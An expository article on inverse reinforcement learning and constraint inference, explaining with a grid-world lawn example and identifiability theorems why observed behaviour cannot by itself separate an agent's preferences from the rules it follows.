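# Separating Task Preferences from Rules in Observed Behaviour

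## Preferences, rules and the behaviour that mixes them

An agent's behaviour usually reflects both what it is trying to achieve and the rules it follows. A courier, for example, wants to deliver parcels quickly and also stops at red lights. An observer who has only a record of the courier's movements has to work out which turns and stops serve the delivery and which come from the traffic code. A *task preference* is what the agent is trying to achieve, such as delivering the parcels, expressed as a reward function that scores its actions. A *rule*, such as stopping at red lights, limits how the agent may pursue its task and should still hold when the task changes.

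Inverse reinforcement learning infers reward functions from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to give artificial agents a reward to work from. Agents need this help because many rewards are hard to write down. In driving, for example, nobody can easily say how much weight each consideration should get (Abbeel and Ng, 2004, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety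 and scenery.

A reward function of this kind does not represent rules separately from preferences. If drivers never use a certain street, its fitted reward is low, whether they avoid it because they find it ugly or because the police fine anyone who enters it.

### A lawn between the start and the goal

The standard model of such behaviour is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$ (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions $A$, a probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking that action in that state.

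An agent in a grid with two rows of five cells starts at the bottom left and has to reach the bottom right. A wall separates the rows except at the two ends, which leaves only two sensible routes. The middle cell of the bottom row is a lawn, and the other cells are pavement. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. The direct route runs along the bottom row and crosses the lawn. It takes 4 steps, for a return of 10 − 4 = 6. The detour goes up, along the top row and down again. It takes 6 steps, for a return of 4. The agent takes the detour. A record of each state and action in such a walk is called a *demonstration*.

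A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Every walk in the grid ends at the goal, so $\gamma$ can be 1 there and the returns of 6 and 4 stand as they are. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest value, and on these numbers it would send the agent across the lawn. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations of a policy $\pi_E$ and looks for a reward under which that policy is the best one:

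$$\text{find } r \text{ such that } V^{\pi_E}_r \ge V^{\pi}_r \text{ for every policy } \pi$$

Many rewards pass this test. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) mentions the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

Real people are not perfect optimisers, and most work since 2008 allows for that with the *maximum entropy model*, which Ziebart and colleagues brought into the field. It assumes that an agent takes a path $\xi$ with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward $R(\xi)$:

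$$P(\xi) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{\beta R(\xi)}\, \mathbb{1}(\xi)$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and $\mathbb{1}(\xi)$ is 1 for a feasible path and 0 for an infeasible one. The parameter $\beta$ sets how closely the agent follows the reward. When $\beta$ is zero, the agent moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches a perfect optimiser. If $\beta = 1$ and we ignore paths that double back, the model gives the direct route a probability of $e^6/(e^6+e^4)$, about 0.88, and the detour about 0.12. A single detour could therefore be a slip, but ten in a row would have a probability below one in a billion, so an observer should look for another explanation.

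In this form, the model suits worlds where each action has one certain outcome. When outcomes are random, it treats the world's randomness as randomness in the agent's choices. Rawat and Rust explain that this biases the model towards risk-seeking. The usual remedy is a step-by-step version, $\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and then continuing to choose actions in the same noisy way.

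The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, P^{\pi}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

An agent on the direct route is on the lawn after two steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its occupancy there is 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081, compared with zero on the detour. Expected discounted reward is the sum of $\rho^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all pairs, divided by $1-\gamma$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected reward under every reward of the form $r(s,a)$, and the same expected cost under every rule whose cost adds up step by step.

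Such a rule enters the model through the *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the agent maximises reward while expected costs stay below set limits:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon_i \;\text{ for each rule } i$$

Each $c_i$ is a cost and each $\epsilon_i$ is the budget for it. Suppose the lawn has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. With a budget of 0, the lawn rule is a *hard constraint*, and the agent never crosses. With a budget of 0.25, it is a *soft constraint*, and the best policy crosses on one walk in four and earns 4.5 on average. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They call a constraint hard when the budget equals the lowest cost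 any path can have, and soft when the budget is higher, since some walks may then exceed it as long as the average does not.

*Constraint inference*, or inverse constrained reinforcement learning, infers the costs from demonstrations. Its methods usually take the reward as known because, as Liu and colleagues put it, various combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. In the grid, the observer would already know that reaching the goal adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1, and would only have to explain the avoidance of the lawn.

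### Four explanations of one detour

Even when the goal and the step cost are known, the detour has several possible causes. Someone may have banned walking on the lawn or put a price on crossing it. The agent may also dislike the feel of grass, or have a false belief about the lawn, such as that the ground is waterlogged and will slow it down.

| Explanation | What differs from the plain grid | Direct route, as the agent values it | Detour |
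|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | The lawn is out of bounds | Unavailable | 4 |
| Price | Crossing carries an expected fine of 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Dislike | The agent's own reward on grass is 3 lower | 3 | 4 |
| False belief | The agent expects mud to cost 3 extra steps | 3 (in truth 6) | 4 |

The figure of 3 is arbitrary. A perfect optimiser takes the same walk for any value above 2, which is the gap between the two routes. The penalty and the dislike are numerically identical, and equivalences of this kind can be proved in general.

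The classical economic account of deterrence, which goes back to Becker in 1968, treats every rule with a penalty as a price. An actor complies when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from a violation. A fine of 30 that a warden collects from one crosser in ten is an expected price of 3, which is enough to keep this agent off the grass. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) compares this account with others that place the force of a rule in the authority behind it, or in the signal it sends about what is appropriate. The disagreement matters for modelling because the table treats a fine as a simple subtraction from the reward. The same paper cites work by Bénabou and Tirole in which the effects of incentives and norms do not simply add, because a weak fine can crowd out the motive that made people comply in the first place. If that happened on the lawn, introducing a fine of 0.50 would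 lead to more crossing, which no fixed price in the model could reproduce.

### Preference, constraint and norm

Modellers use *constraint* to mean a set of state-action pairs that never occur. Scobee and Sastry illustrate this with a generic model of a car that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For a particular car on a particular road, a speed limit rules out speeds above 100 km/h, and the engine's capacity rules out accelerations above 4 m/s². Both exclusions are constraints, and the resulting set does not show which is legal and which is physical. Likewise, a fence around the lawn and a sign beside it would yield the same constraint.

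How a modeller writes a constraint determines where it applies. Scobee and Sastry allow constraints on states, actions and features. An observer of the grid could exclude either the middle cell of the bottom row or grass. Both constraints fit the detour equally well, but only the one on grass applies in a different park.

Norms are a narrower category than constraints. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform a type of action in a given context, provided that enough people in a community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. This demand distinguishes norms from shared preferences. Putting milk in coffee is a widespread preference, since many people do it but nobody insists that others do. Queueing for the coffee is a norm because people expect it of one another. A rule that one person keeps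 privately, such as never working on Sundays, can constrain that person's behaviour without being a norm.

Researchers disagree about whether the definition of a norm should include sanctions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions and separate from both physical limits and the agent's own task. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* leaves sanctions out because a community might uphold a norm without ever needing to sanction anyone. The second definition is harder for an observer to apply, since a norm that nobody breaks produces no sanctions to record.

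Behaviour alone can show, at most, that people comply with a norm. When the norm is a prohibition, behaviour is weak evidence even of compliance, because there is usually nothing to see when people comply. Behaviour may also be common because many people want the same thing. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* gives the example of a hot day at the beach, when many people eat ice cream and many queue at the stand, but only the queuing is guided by a norm. People queue in much the same way and eat in many different ways, and such uniformity makes a norm more likely. Waiting also goes against a person's self-interest, which calls for an explanation. The detour in the grid similarly loses the agent 2 points per walk, but a loss is equally expected under the price and the dislike. Better evidence comes from outside the walk, such as a sign, a spoken instruction, or somebody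 shouting at a person on the grass.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems*, turn the distinction into a formula. They read each agent's reward function as its individual desires and treat a norm as a yes-or-no test on an agent's history of behaviour. The agent then maximises its own reward minus the expected cost of violating whatever norms it believes to be in force. For a single norm this comes to

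$$R'(\xi) = R(\xi) - q\,C\,v(\xi)$$

where $q$ is the agent's confidence that the norm exists, $C$ is how much violating it would trouble the agent, and $v(\xi)$ is 1 if the path breaks the norm and 0 otherwise. The agent in the grid makes the detour whenever $qC$ exceeds 2. It may be 80% sure of a norm that it takes fairly seriously ($C = 5$), or 30% sure of one that it takes very seriously ($C = 10$). The observer sees the same walk in both cases. To get further, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan have their agents assume that everybody shares the same norms, and then pool apparent sacrifices of self-interest across a whole population.

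Li and colleagues tested how much current language models learn from each kind of evidence. They placed a model as a newcomer in simulated communities, such as a café or a clothing shop on a grid, each with one of 50 arbitrary norms. Breaking the norm was always physically possible, but it drew a public red mark. The newcomer had 200 steps to work out the norm while running its own errands. In later test episodes, the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 95.7% of its errands, but it completed every errand without a violation in only 55.3% of episodes. The main difficulty was finding the norm rather than obeying it. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of complete, violation-free episodes rose from 44.0% to 90.7% when the experimenters told it the norm.

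The models' stated beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after violations by others, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol continued to believe that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups, despite 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this. Unpunished moves can rule out a suspected norm, and most human participants in the same task reported learning at least partly by watching others, so the failure is partly the models' own. But compliant behaviour can only rule out suspected norms, and cannot show that anyone demands compliance with those that remain.

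*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) disputes that there is an underlying preference to recover. It argues that people construct preferences from memory, identity and the social context of the moment, rather than having them before social life and then acting on them. The paper contrasts this view with inverse reinforcement learning, whose assumption of a fixed reward fails when someone chooses rock music at one time and electronic music later. This objection is strongest for long records and for tastes formed by social life; over a few walks through a park, a fixed reward is a tolerable approximation. The objection still casts some doubt on the "dislike" row of the table, since an aversion to walking on grass may come from growing up among people who shouted at anyone who did.

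### Reasons for separating them

The most practical reason to separate preferences from rules is that rules should carry over to new tasks. Suppose that, from the earlier walks, one robot has learned a ban on crossing the lawn and another has learned a penalty of 3 for crossing it. Both take the 6-step detour, so their behaviour doesn't show which has learned the ban. Roadworks then lengthen the detour to 10 steps, and its return falls to 0. The robot with the ban still goes round, but the robot with the penalty walks over the lawn, because that route returns 3 even after the penalty.

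Liu and colleagues give an example in which a far smaller change is enough. The shortest path earns 10 but passes through a state that the expert avoids, while the next shortest earns 9. A penalty of 1.1 on the avoided state explains the expert's choice, because it reduces the value of the short path to 8.9. But if the value of the longer path then falls from 9 to 8.8, the agent takes the short path through the avoided state. This is a reason to infer a ban instead of a penalty only if the expert was following a ban. If the expert was weighing up a fine, inferring a ban would be a mistake and would send an ambulance the long way round.

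Someone may also want an assistant to serve a person's goals without copying that person's conduct. An assistant that imitates a commuter who cuts across the lawn when late will cut across it too. The commuter wants to arrive on time, and the neighbours want the assistant to keep off the grass. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan describe systems that mainly serve their users' goals while complying with society's norms. Such a system has to get the rule from somewhere other than the commuter's own walks. In Scobee and Sastry's method, for example, a single demonstration that crosses the lawn prevents the algorithm from inferring a ban on crossing it.

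Work on altruism offers a close parallel. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model agents that weigh their own welfare against that of others. They find that observing the same agents in different groups reliably separates what each agent wants from how much it cares about the others. They can then generate behaviour that pursues the same wants at any chosen level of altruism, including levels the observed agents never showed.

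The remaining reason for separating preferences from rules is that separate rules can be inspected. Designers of earlier systems often wrote norms into the reward by hand. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) points out that this takes expert knowledge of both the domain and the rules, and argues for learning norms from people's behaviour instead. But an agent that learns them as part of a single reward can report that going round the lawn is best, but not whether the reason is a norm, a habit or convenience. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* adds that such an agent cannot recognise a conflict between two norms, because it has no representation of either, so it cannot explain to a surprised bystander why it followed one and broke the other.

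## Why the same behaviour fits many splits

Even when an agent keeps no rules at all, an observer has many rewards to choose from. Some of them differ only in their units. Doubling every reward in the park, step costs included, doubles the return of every route and leaves a perfect optimiser's choice where it was. Others differ in when the agent collects its reward, and these cause more trouble. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave their general form. Attach an arbitrary number $\eta(s)$, a potential, to each state, and pay the agent the change in potential at every move:

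$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\eta(s') - \eta(s)$$

The new reward has the same best policies as the old one for any choice of potential. This change is called *potential shaping*, after reward shaping, in which a designer adds training rewards meant to guide a learning agent without changing what it finally learns to do.

Shaping does not change behaviour because the rewards it adds cancel. Each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so only the potentials at the two ends of the path remain. Without discounting, the shaping rewards around any loop sum to zero, so an agent gains nothing by going in circles (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). In the park, every walk has the same start and goal, so shaping adds the same amount to every route.

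Suppose a walker crosses the lawn. The plain reward explains this, since the direct route returns 6 and the detour 4. A reward that also subtracts 5 for the step onto the grass and adds 5 for the step off it explains the walk equally well. It describes somebody who hates stepping onto grass and is delighted to leave it, and no number of walks through the same park would show whether that is true. The dislike of grass from the earlier table, by contrast, changes the walk because it subtracts 3 on the lawn and never adds the 3 back.

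Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, may make the best policy suboptimal in some environment. Many more rewards fit the behaviour of a perfect optimiser in a single known environment, including one that gives the agent 1 for doing whatever it did and 0 for anything else.

Noise in the agent's choices narrows the field, because the frequencies of its mistakes carry information about how much each mistake costs. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains open under the step-by-step maximum entropy model. Suppose the observer knows the agent's policy $\pi_E$ perfectly, along with the environment, the discount factor and the noise parameter $\beta$. The rewards that fit are then

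$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_E(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

for any function $V$ at all. Each choice of $V$ gives one reward, and $V$ turns out to be the value of each state to an agent with that reward. The last two terms are potential shaping with $\eta = -V$, so under this model shaping is the only freedom left.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. A grid of ten cells with four actions in each has 40 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 30 independent probabilities, three per cell, because the four in each cell must sum to one. That leaves ten free numbers, one per cell. Setting them all to zero gives a reward equal to the logarithm of the policy, which describes an agent that looks no further than its next step and finds each turn on the way to the office rewarding in itself. Cao and colleagues regard it as the basic difficulty of the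 field that behaviour does not separate what an agent likes now from what it expects to like later.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result beyond finite sets of states and actions, where the reward is determined only up to shaping and changes on events with probability zero. Other methods pick one reward by convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses normalisation constraints, such as fixing the reward of one action in each state. Such a convention makes the answer unique but adds no evidence about what the agent wants.

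### Turning a limit into a price

Rules add a second source of ambiguity. The main results on it come from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe behaviour by its occupancy measure $\rho$ and consider an agent that solves

$$\max_{\rho}\; \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a) - f(\rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c_i(s,a) \le b_i \;\text{ for each rule } i$$

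Since $\rho$ measures shares of time, each limit $b_i$ is the earlier budget $\epsilon_i$ multiplied by $1-\gamma$. The regulariser $f$ is new. It is a strictly convex function that discourages extreme behaviour and guarantees a single best $\rho$. If $f$ rewards the agent for random choices, with weight $1/\beta$, the result is the noisy agent of the maximum entropy model.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that there is a number $\lambda_i \ge 0$ for each rule, its *multiplier*, such that the constrained agent behaves exactly like an unconstrained agent whose reward is

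$$r(s,a) - \sum_i \lambda_i\, c_i(s,a)$$

The proof uses standard duality theory to replace each limit with a penalty per unit of cost. The agent exceeds the limit if the penalty is too low and stays further below it than necessary if the penalty is too high. At the right penalty it exactly meets the limit, unless it would have stayed below the limit anyway, in which case the penalty is zero. Strict convexity ensures that only one behaviour is best at that penalty, so the agent with penalties must behave exactly like the agent with limits. The theorem also requires that some way of behaving uses every action and keeps within the limits.

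The noisy walker in the park, with $\beta = 1$, illustrates the size of such a charge. Without a rule, the walker crosses on 88% of walks. If the park allows crossing on only one walk in four, the limit binds and the odds of crossing fall to one to three. The charge that produces these odds is 2 + ln 3, or about 3.10. The 2 cancels the advantage of the direct route, which makes the odds even, and the ln 3 lowers them to one to three. A walker with this limit, one who expects a fine of 3.10 and one who dislikes grass by 3.10 leave statistically identical records.

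The penalty rises as the budget tightens, from about 6.60 for a budget of one crossing per hundred walks to infinity as the budget approaches zero. No finite penalty reproduces a ban exactly, because a noisy agent will sometimes cross anyway. With a penalty of 3, the walker still crosses on 27% of walks, so the chance of seeing no crossings in ten walks is about 4%. With a penalty of 10, the walker crosses about once in 3,000 walks, and few observers have enough data to distinguish that from a ban. The calculation also assumes that $\beta$ is known. When it isn't, a careful agent facing a low penalty can look like a careless one facing a high penalty.

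For perfect optimisers the equivalence is weaker, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show with a counterexample. An agent chooses between two actions worth 0 and 1, and may take the better one at most three quarters of the time. Its best policy is to take it exactly that often. The corresponding penalty is 1, which makes both actions worth 0, so every policy is optimal, including those that break the limit. Similarly, for the walker who may cross on at most one walk in four, a penalty of 2 makes both routes worth 4, so the penalty alone doesn't explain why the walker crosses on exactly one walk in four.

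### When neither the reward nor the rule is known

An observer who knows neither the reward nor the rule can run this argument backwards. Let $\rho_E$ be the observed behaviour and $r_0$ any reward that makes it optimal without constraints. Now choose any cost $c$ and any multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$. Raise the reward to $r_1 = r_0 + \lambda c$, and set the limit at the cost the agent was seen to incur, $b = \sum \rho_E\, c$. Every behaviour $\rho$ that respects this limit satisfies

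$$\sum \rho\, r_1 - f(\rho) \;=\; \Big[\sum \rho\, r_0 - f(\rho)\Big] + \lambda \sum \rho\, c \;\le\; \Big[\sum \rho_E\, r_0 - f(\rho_E)\Big] + \lambda b$$

The bracket on the right is at least as large as the one on the left because $\rho_E$ is optimal for $r_0$, and $\sum \rho\, c$ is at most $b$ because $\rho$ obeys the rule. The right-hand side is what the observed behaviour earns under $r_1$. No permitted behaviour earns more, so the observed behaviour is still optimal. The argument does not require strict convexity, and it also holds for perfect optimisers.

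Any behaviour that a preference alone can explain thus has a second explanation, in which the agent wants something more strongly and a rule holds it back. For a noisy walker who crosses on one walk in four, all of these fit:

| Agent's own reward on grass, compared with pavement | Rule | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −3.10 | None | None |
| −1 | At most one crossing in four | 2.10 |
| 0 | At most one crossing in four | 3.10 |
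| +5 | At most one crossing in four | 8.10 |

The rule could also be about something other than the lawn. The observer could suppose that the walker dislikes grass by 3.10, loves the upper row, and obeys a rule against taking the upper row on more than three walks in four. Most people would reject this explanation as contrived, but the record does not contradict it, so they would be relying on their own sense of which rules are plausible.

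In all these explanations, the agent goes exactly as far as the limit allows, so an observer who knows the limit independently can rule some of them out. If the park allows crossing on one walk in two, and the walker crosses on only one in four, the limit is not binding. Its multiplier is therefore zero, and it cannot be the reason for the walker's restraint.

### Two actions and a cap

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate the effect of a known rule with an agent that has one state and two actions. The first action is worth 0 and the second is worth 2, the noise parameter is 1, and a rule caps the second action at 75% of choices. The agent would take the second action 88% of the time without the cap, but takes it exactly 75% of the time with the cap.

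An observer who ignores the cap sees odds of three to one. Under the maximum entropy model, the gap in reward is the logarithm of the odds, so the observer infers a gap of ln 3, about 1.10, when the true gap is 2. No other gap fits these odds if the model leaves out the cap, and more data would not correct the error because the frequencies settle at 75%.

An observer who knows about the cap reaches a less precise conclusion. A gap of ln 3, about 1.10, would lead the agent to choose the second action 75% of the time even without the cap. Any larger gap would also produce 75%, because the cap limits the rate, so every gap of at least ln 3 fits, including the true value of 2. If someone then lifts the cap, the first observer predicts that the agent will stay at 75%, while the second predicts only that the rate will be at least 75%. The rate in fact rises to 88%.

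The first observer's error has a predictable direction. A binding limit can hide how much an agent wants what the rule restricts, but not an aversion to it, so someone who overlooks the rule will underestimate how much the agent wants the restricted thing. Even when observers cannot find the exact reward, they therefore have a lower bound on the agent's liking for it, provided the rest of their model is right.

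### All the rewards that fit

The general result of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describes every reward compatible with a given behaviour and a given set of rules. For the noisy agent of the maximum entropy model, it reads

$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_E(a \mid s) \;+\; \underbrace{\gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\eta(s') \mid s,a] - \eta(s)}_{\text{potential shaping}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i\ \text{binding}} \lambda_i\, c_i(s,a)}_{\text{what the rules may hide}}$$

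for any potential $\eta$ and any multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$. The sum runs over the rules whose limit the agent has just reached. If no limit binds, the last term disappears and Cao and colleagues' result returns.

Other regularisers add one more term. Entropy makes the agent take every action sometimes, but an agent with a different $f$ may never take some of them. The observer can then lower the reward of an unused action as far as they like without changing the behaviour. In the two-action example without a cap, the paper replaces entropy with half the sum of squared probabilities. The agent then always takes the second action, and any reward gap of at least 1 fits. The paper therefore attributes Cao and colleagues' result, where only shaping remains open, to entropy. If people never take some actions, because they don't think of them or because the actions are much too bad, their behaviour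 fits more splits than the standard model allows.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the costs $c_i$ and the limits $b_i$ and is looking only for the reward. Liu and colleagues note that constrained inverse reinforcement learning in general builds predefined constraints into the search for a reward and does not try to infer them. Constraint inference takes the reward as given and looks for the constraints. When the reward and the constraints are both unknown, the sum over binding rules runs over every rule the observer can imagine, with each limit set at the observed cost.

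### What carries over to a new environment

All the compatible rewards make the observed behaviour optimal under the original rules and dynamics, so an observer who only wants to reproduce the behaviour under those conditions can use any of them. The choice matters when the rules or dynamics change, because the rewards can then favour different behaviour.

The walker who crosses the lawn shows how shaping fails. One of the rewards that fitted the walker's behaviour subtracted 5 for moving right from the second cell onto the lawn and added 5 for moving right from the lawn. If the park builds a footbridge, moving right from the second cell leads straight to the fourth. The direct route then takes 3 steps and is worth 7 to the walker, compared with 4 for the detour. Under the shaped reward, the walker still loses 5 on entering the bridge but doesn't get it back, because the bridge skips the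 lawn. The direct route is then worth only 2, so the observer wrongly predicts the detour.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for the noisy agent, all the rewards that fit lead to the same behaviour under every setting of the limits and every small change in the dynamics if and only if each of them equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant does no harm in their model, which never ends, because it adds the same total to every policy. On walks that stop at the goal, an extra reward per step would favour longer routes, unless the agent kept collecting it after arriving. The core of the proof is that, however small the permitted changes, there are always two sets of dynamics whose shaping terms have only constants in common. An observer who allows every possible reward therefore never meets the condition in any environment with more than one state.

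*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an extreme example. An agent wants to be in one of two states, but at every step it has a 75% chance of landing in the other, whatever it does. Since its actions make no difference, the true reward with its sign reversed fits its behaviour perfectly. In an environment where actions do matter, an agent with the reversed reward would avoid the state that the first agent wanted. The same paper proves that a reward learned from one agent can transfer approximately to dynamics close enough to the original. Improving on this requires demonstrations under different dynamics, which the observer selects in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026).

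With a single environment, the observer has to restrict the rewards in advance. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r = \Phi w$, where each column of the matrix $\Phi$ holds one feature's value at every state-action pair. Let the columns of $U$ span the potential shaping terms, and let the columns of $C$ be the costs of the known rules. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the behaviour of the noisy agent determines the reward exactly if

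$$\operatorname{rank}[\,\Phi,\; U,\; C\,] = \operatorname{rank}\Phi + \operatorname{rank}[\,U,\; C\,]$$

No nonzero combination of features may equal a combination of shaping terms and rule penalties. When this condition holds, the reward cannot be confused with shaping or the rules. An observer who knows the dynamics and the rules can check the condition by computer before collecting any data.

The condition is hard to satisfy. It always fails in the two-action example, because shaping adds the same constant to both actions, the rule's cost applies only to the second, and together they can reproduce any reward. It also fails in the park example if the rule limits time on grass and grass is also a feature of the reward, because that feature is then identical to the rule's cost. To satisfy the condition, the observer must assume that the agent neither likes nor dislikes grass itself, which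 rules out dislike as an explanation before the walk begins. That may be reasonable for a delivery robot designed without preferences about ground cover, but for a person it assumes an answer to the question the observer wanted the data to settle.

If the rules are also unknown, every candidate rule adds a column to $C$. If the observer thinks any state-action pair might have its own limit, the columns can reproduce every reward, so no set of features passes the test.

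### A grid with two limits

The 2023 paper tests these results in a grid of 36 cells. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Two cells give a reward of 0.5 and the rest give none. Two rectangular blocks of cells are restricted, and the agent may spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compared four methods. Two knew the limits, and two treated the agent as unconstrained. Within each pair, one method could place rewards only on the 20 boundary cells and the other could place them on all 36. The boundary features satisfy the rank condition, but the full set does not, because a method that can place rewards on every cell can place them on only the restricted cells, and such a reward is indistinguishable from the cost of the rule.

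All four methods learned from the agent's exact occupancy measure, so there was no sampling error. The experimenters then computed the behaviour that each learned reward would produce, first with the limits in force and then without them. The occupancy error is the sum of absolute differences from the agent's occupancy measure, with a maximum of 2. The value loss is the shortfall under the true reward, including the entropy bonus.

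| Method | Occupancy error, limits in force | Value loss, limits in force | Occupancy error, limits lifted | Value loss, limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits known, boundary cells | 9.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Limits known, all cells | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.021 | 0.0017 |
| Limits ignored, boundary cells | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Limits ignored, all cells | 0.0093 | 0.010 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

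The method that was given the limits and used only boundary cells recovered the reward almost perfectly, as the theory predicts. The method that was given the limits but used all cells matched the agent closely at first. Its occupancy error grew about 12,000-fold when the limits were removed, but remained small. When the rank condition fails, bad rewards fit the data, but the algorithm may still find a reward close to a good one by chance.

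Of the two methods that ignored the limits, the one that could use all cells did about ten times better than the one confined to the boundary while the limits were in force. After the experimenters lifted the limits, it had twice the value loss. Because it could use all cells, it encoded the two limits as low rewards on the restricted cells, much as a dislike of grass can stand in for a rule about grass. This improved its fit to the demonstrations but made it transfer worse. An occupancy error of 0.28 means that about 14% of the agent's discounted time was misplaced. An observer who judged the two methods by their fit to the demonstrations would have chosen the one with the higher value loss once the limits were gone.

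The setting favours the winning method, which was given the rules, the limits, the dynamics and the fact that only boundary cells could carry a reward. Few observers of real behaviour know any of these for certain. The grid also has only one agent, and its noise follows the assumed model exactly.

A second experiment in the same grid used between 10 and 10,000 recorded trajectories, with ten repetitions. As the data grew, the methods that were given the limits came steadily closer to the agent's policy, while those without them kept a large error. Accuracy on the reward depended heavily on how the method bounded the size of the weights. Bounding the sum of their absolute values recovered the reward much more accurately than bounding the sum of their squares, whether or not the method was given the limits, and more demonstrations could not make up the difference. The first bound favours rewards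 that are zero almost everywhere, which was a good guess here because the true reward was zero in 34 of the 36 cells.

Similarly, the paper's guarantee for finite data ensures good behaviour under the rules and dynamics of the demonstrations, but not that the reward is right. For 36 features that each mark one cell, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95% confidence, the guarantee requires about 23,000 trajectories of 42 steps to ensure a value within 0.1 of the agent's.

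### A longer detour

Lengthening the detour can distinguish a ban from a penalty, as the roadworks did for the two robots. Suppose building work slows walkers on the upper row until the shortest detour counts as 9 steps, so that the detour's return falls to 1. A perfect optimiser would then cross if crossing carried a penalty of 3, but not if it were banned.

If the agent crosses, the observer can rule out a ban. If it still takes the detour, the observer can rule out a penalty of 3 but not every penalty. Crossing returns 6 minus the penalty and the detour returns 1, so the observer learns only that the penalty exceeds 5. In general, if the agent still prefers a detour of $L$ steps, the penalty exceeds $L - 4$.

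Lengthening the detour can raise this bound only so far, because the trip is worth 10 and an agent who is free to stay at home will do so once the detour costs more than that. It will then stay at home under a ban, but also at any price above 6. To tell a price of 20 from a ban, the observer would need to see the agent on a more valuable errand, such as fetching a doctor. Lengthening the detour can't distinguish a fine from a dislike of the same size, since it affects both alike, but suspending the fine would.

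A budget and a fixed penalty that produce the same behaviour can produce different behaviour when the detour changes. The noisy walker with a budget of one crossing in four looked exactly like a walker with a penalty of 3.10 for crossing. After the building work, the advantage of the direct route grows from 2 to 5. The walker with the penalty now crosses on 87% of walks, and the walker with the budget still crosses on 25%. To hold the second walker at 25%, the multiplier has to rise from 3.10 to about 6.10. The multiplier measures how large a penalty is needed to keep the agent within the rule in one particular park, so an observer who copies its value into another park may predict behaviour that breaks the rule.

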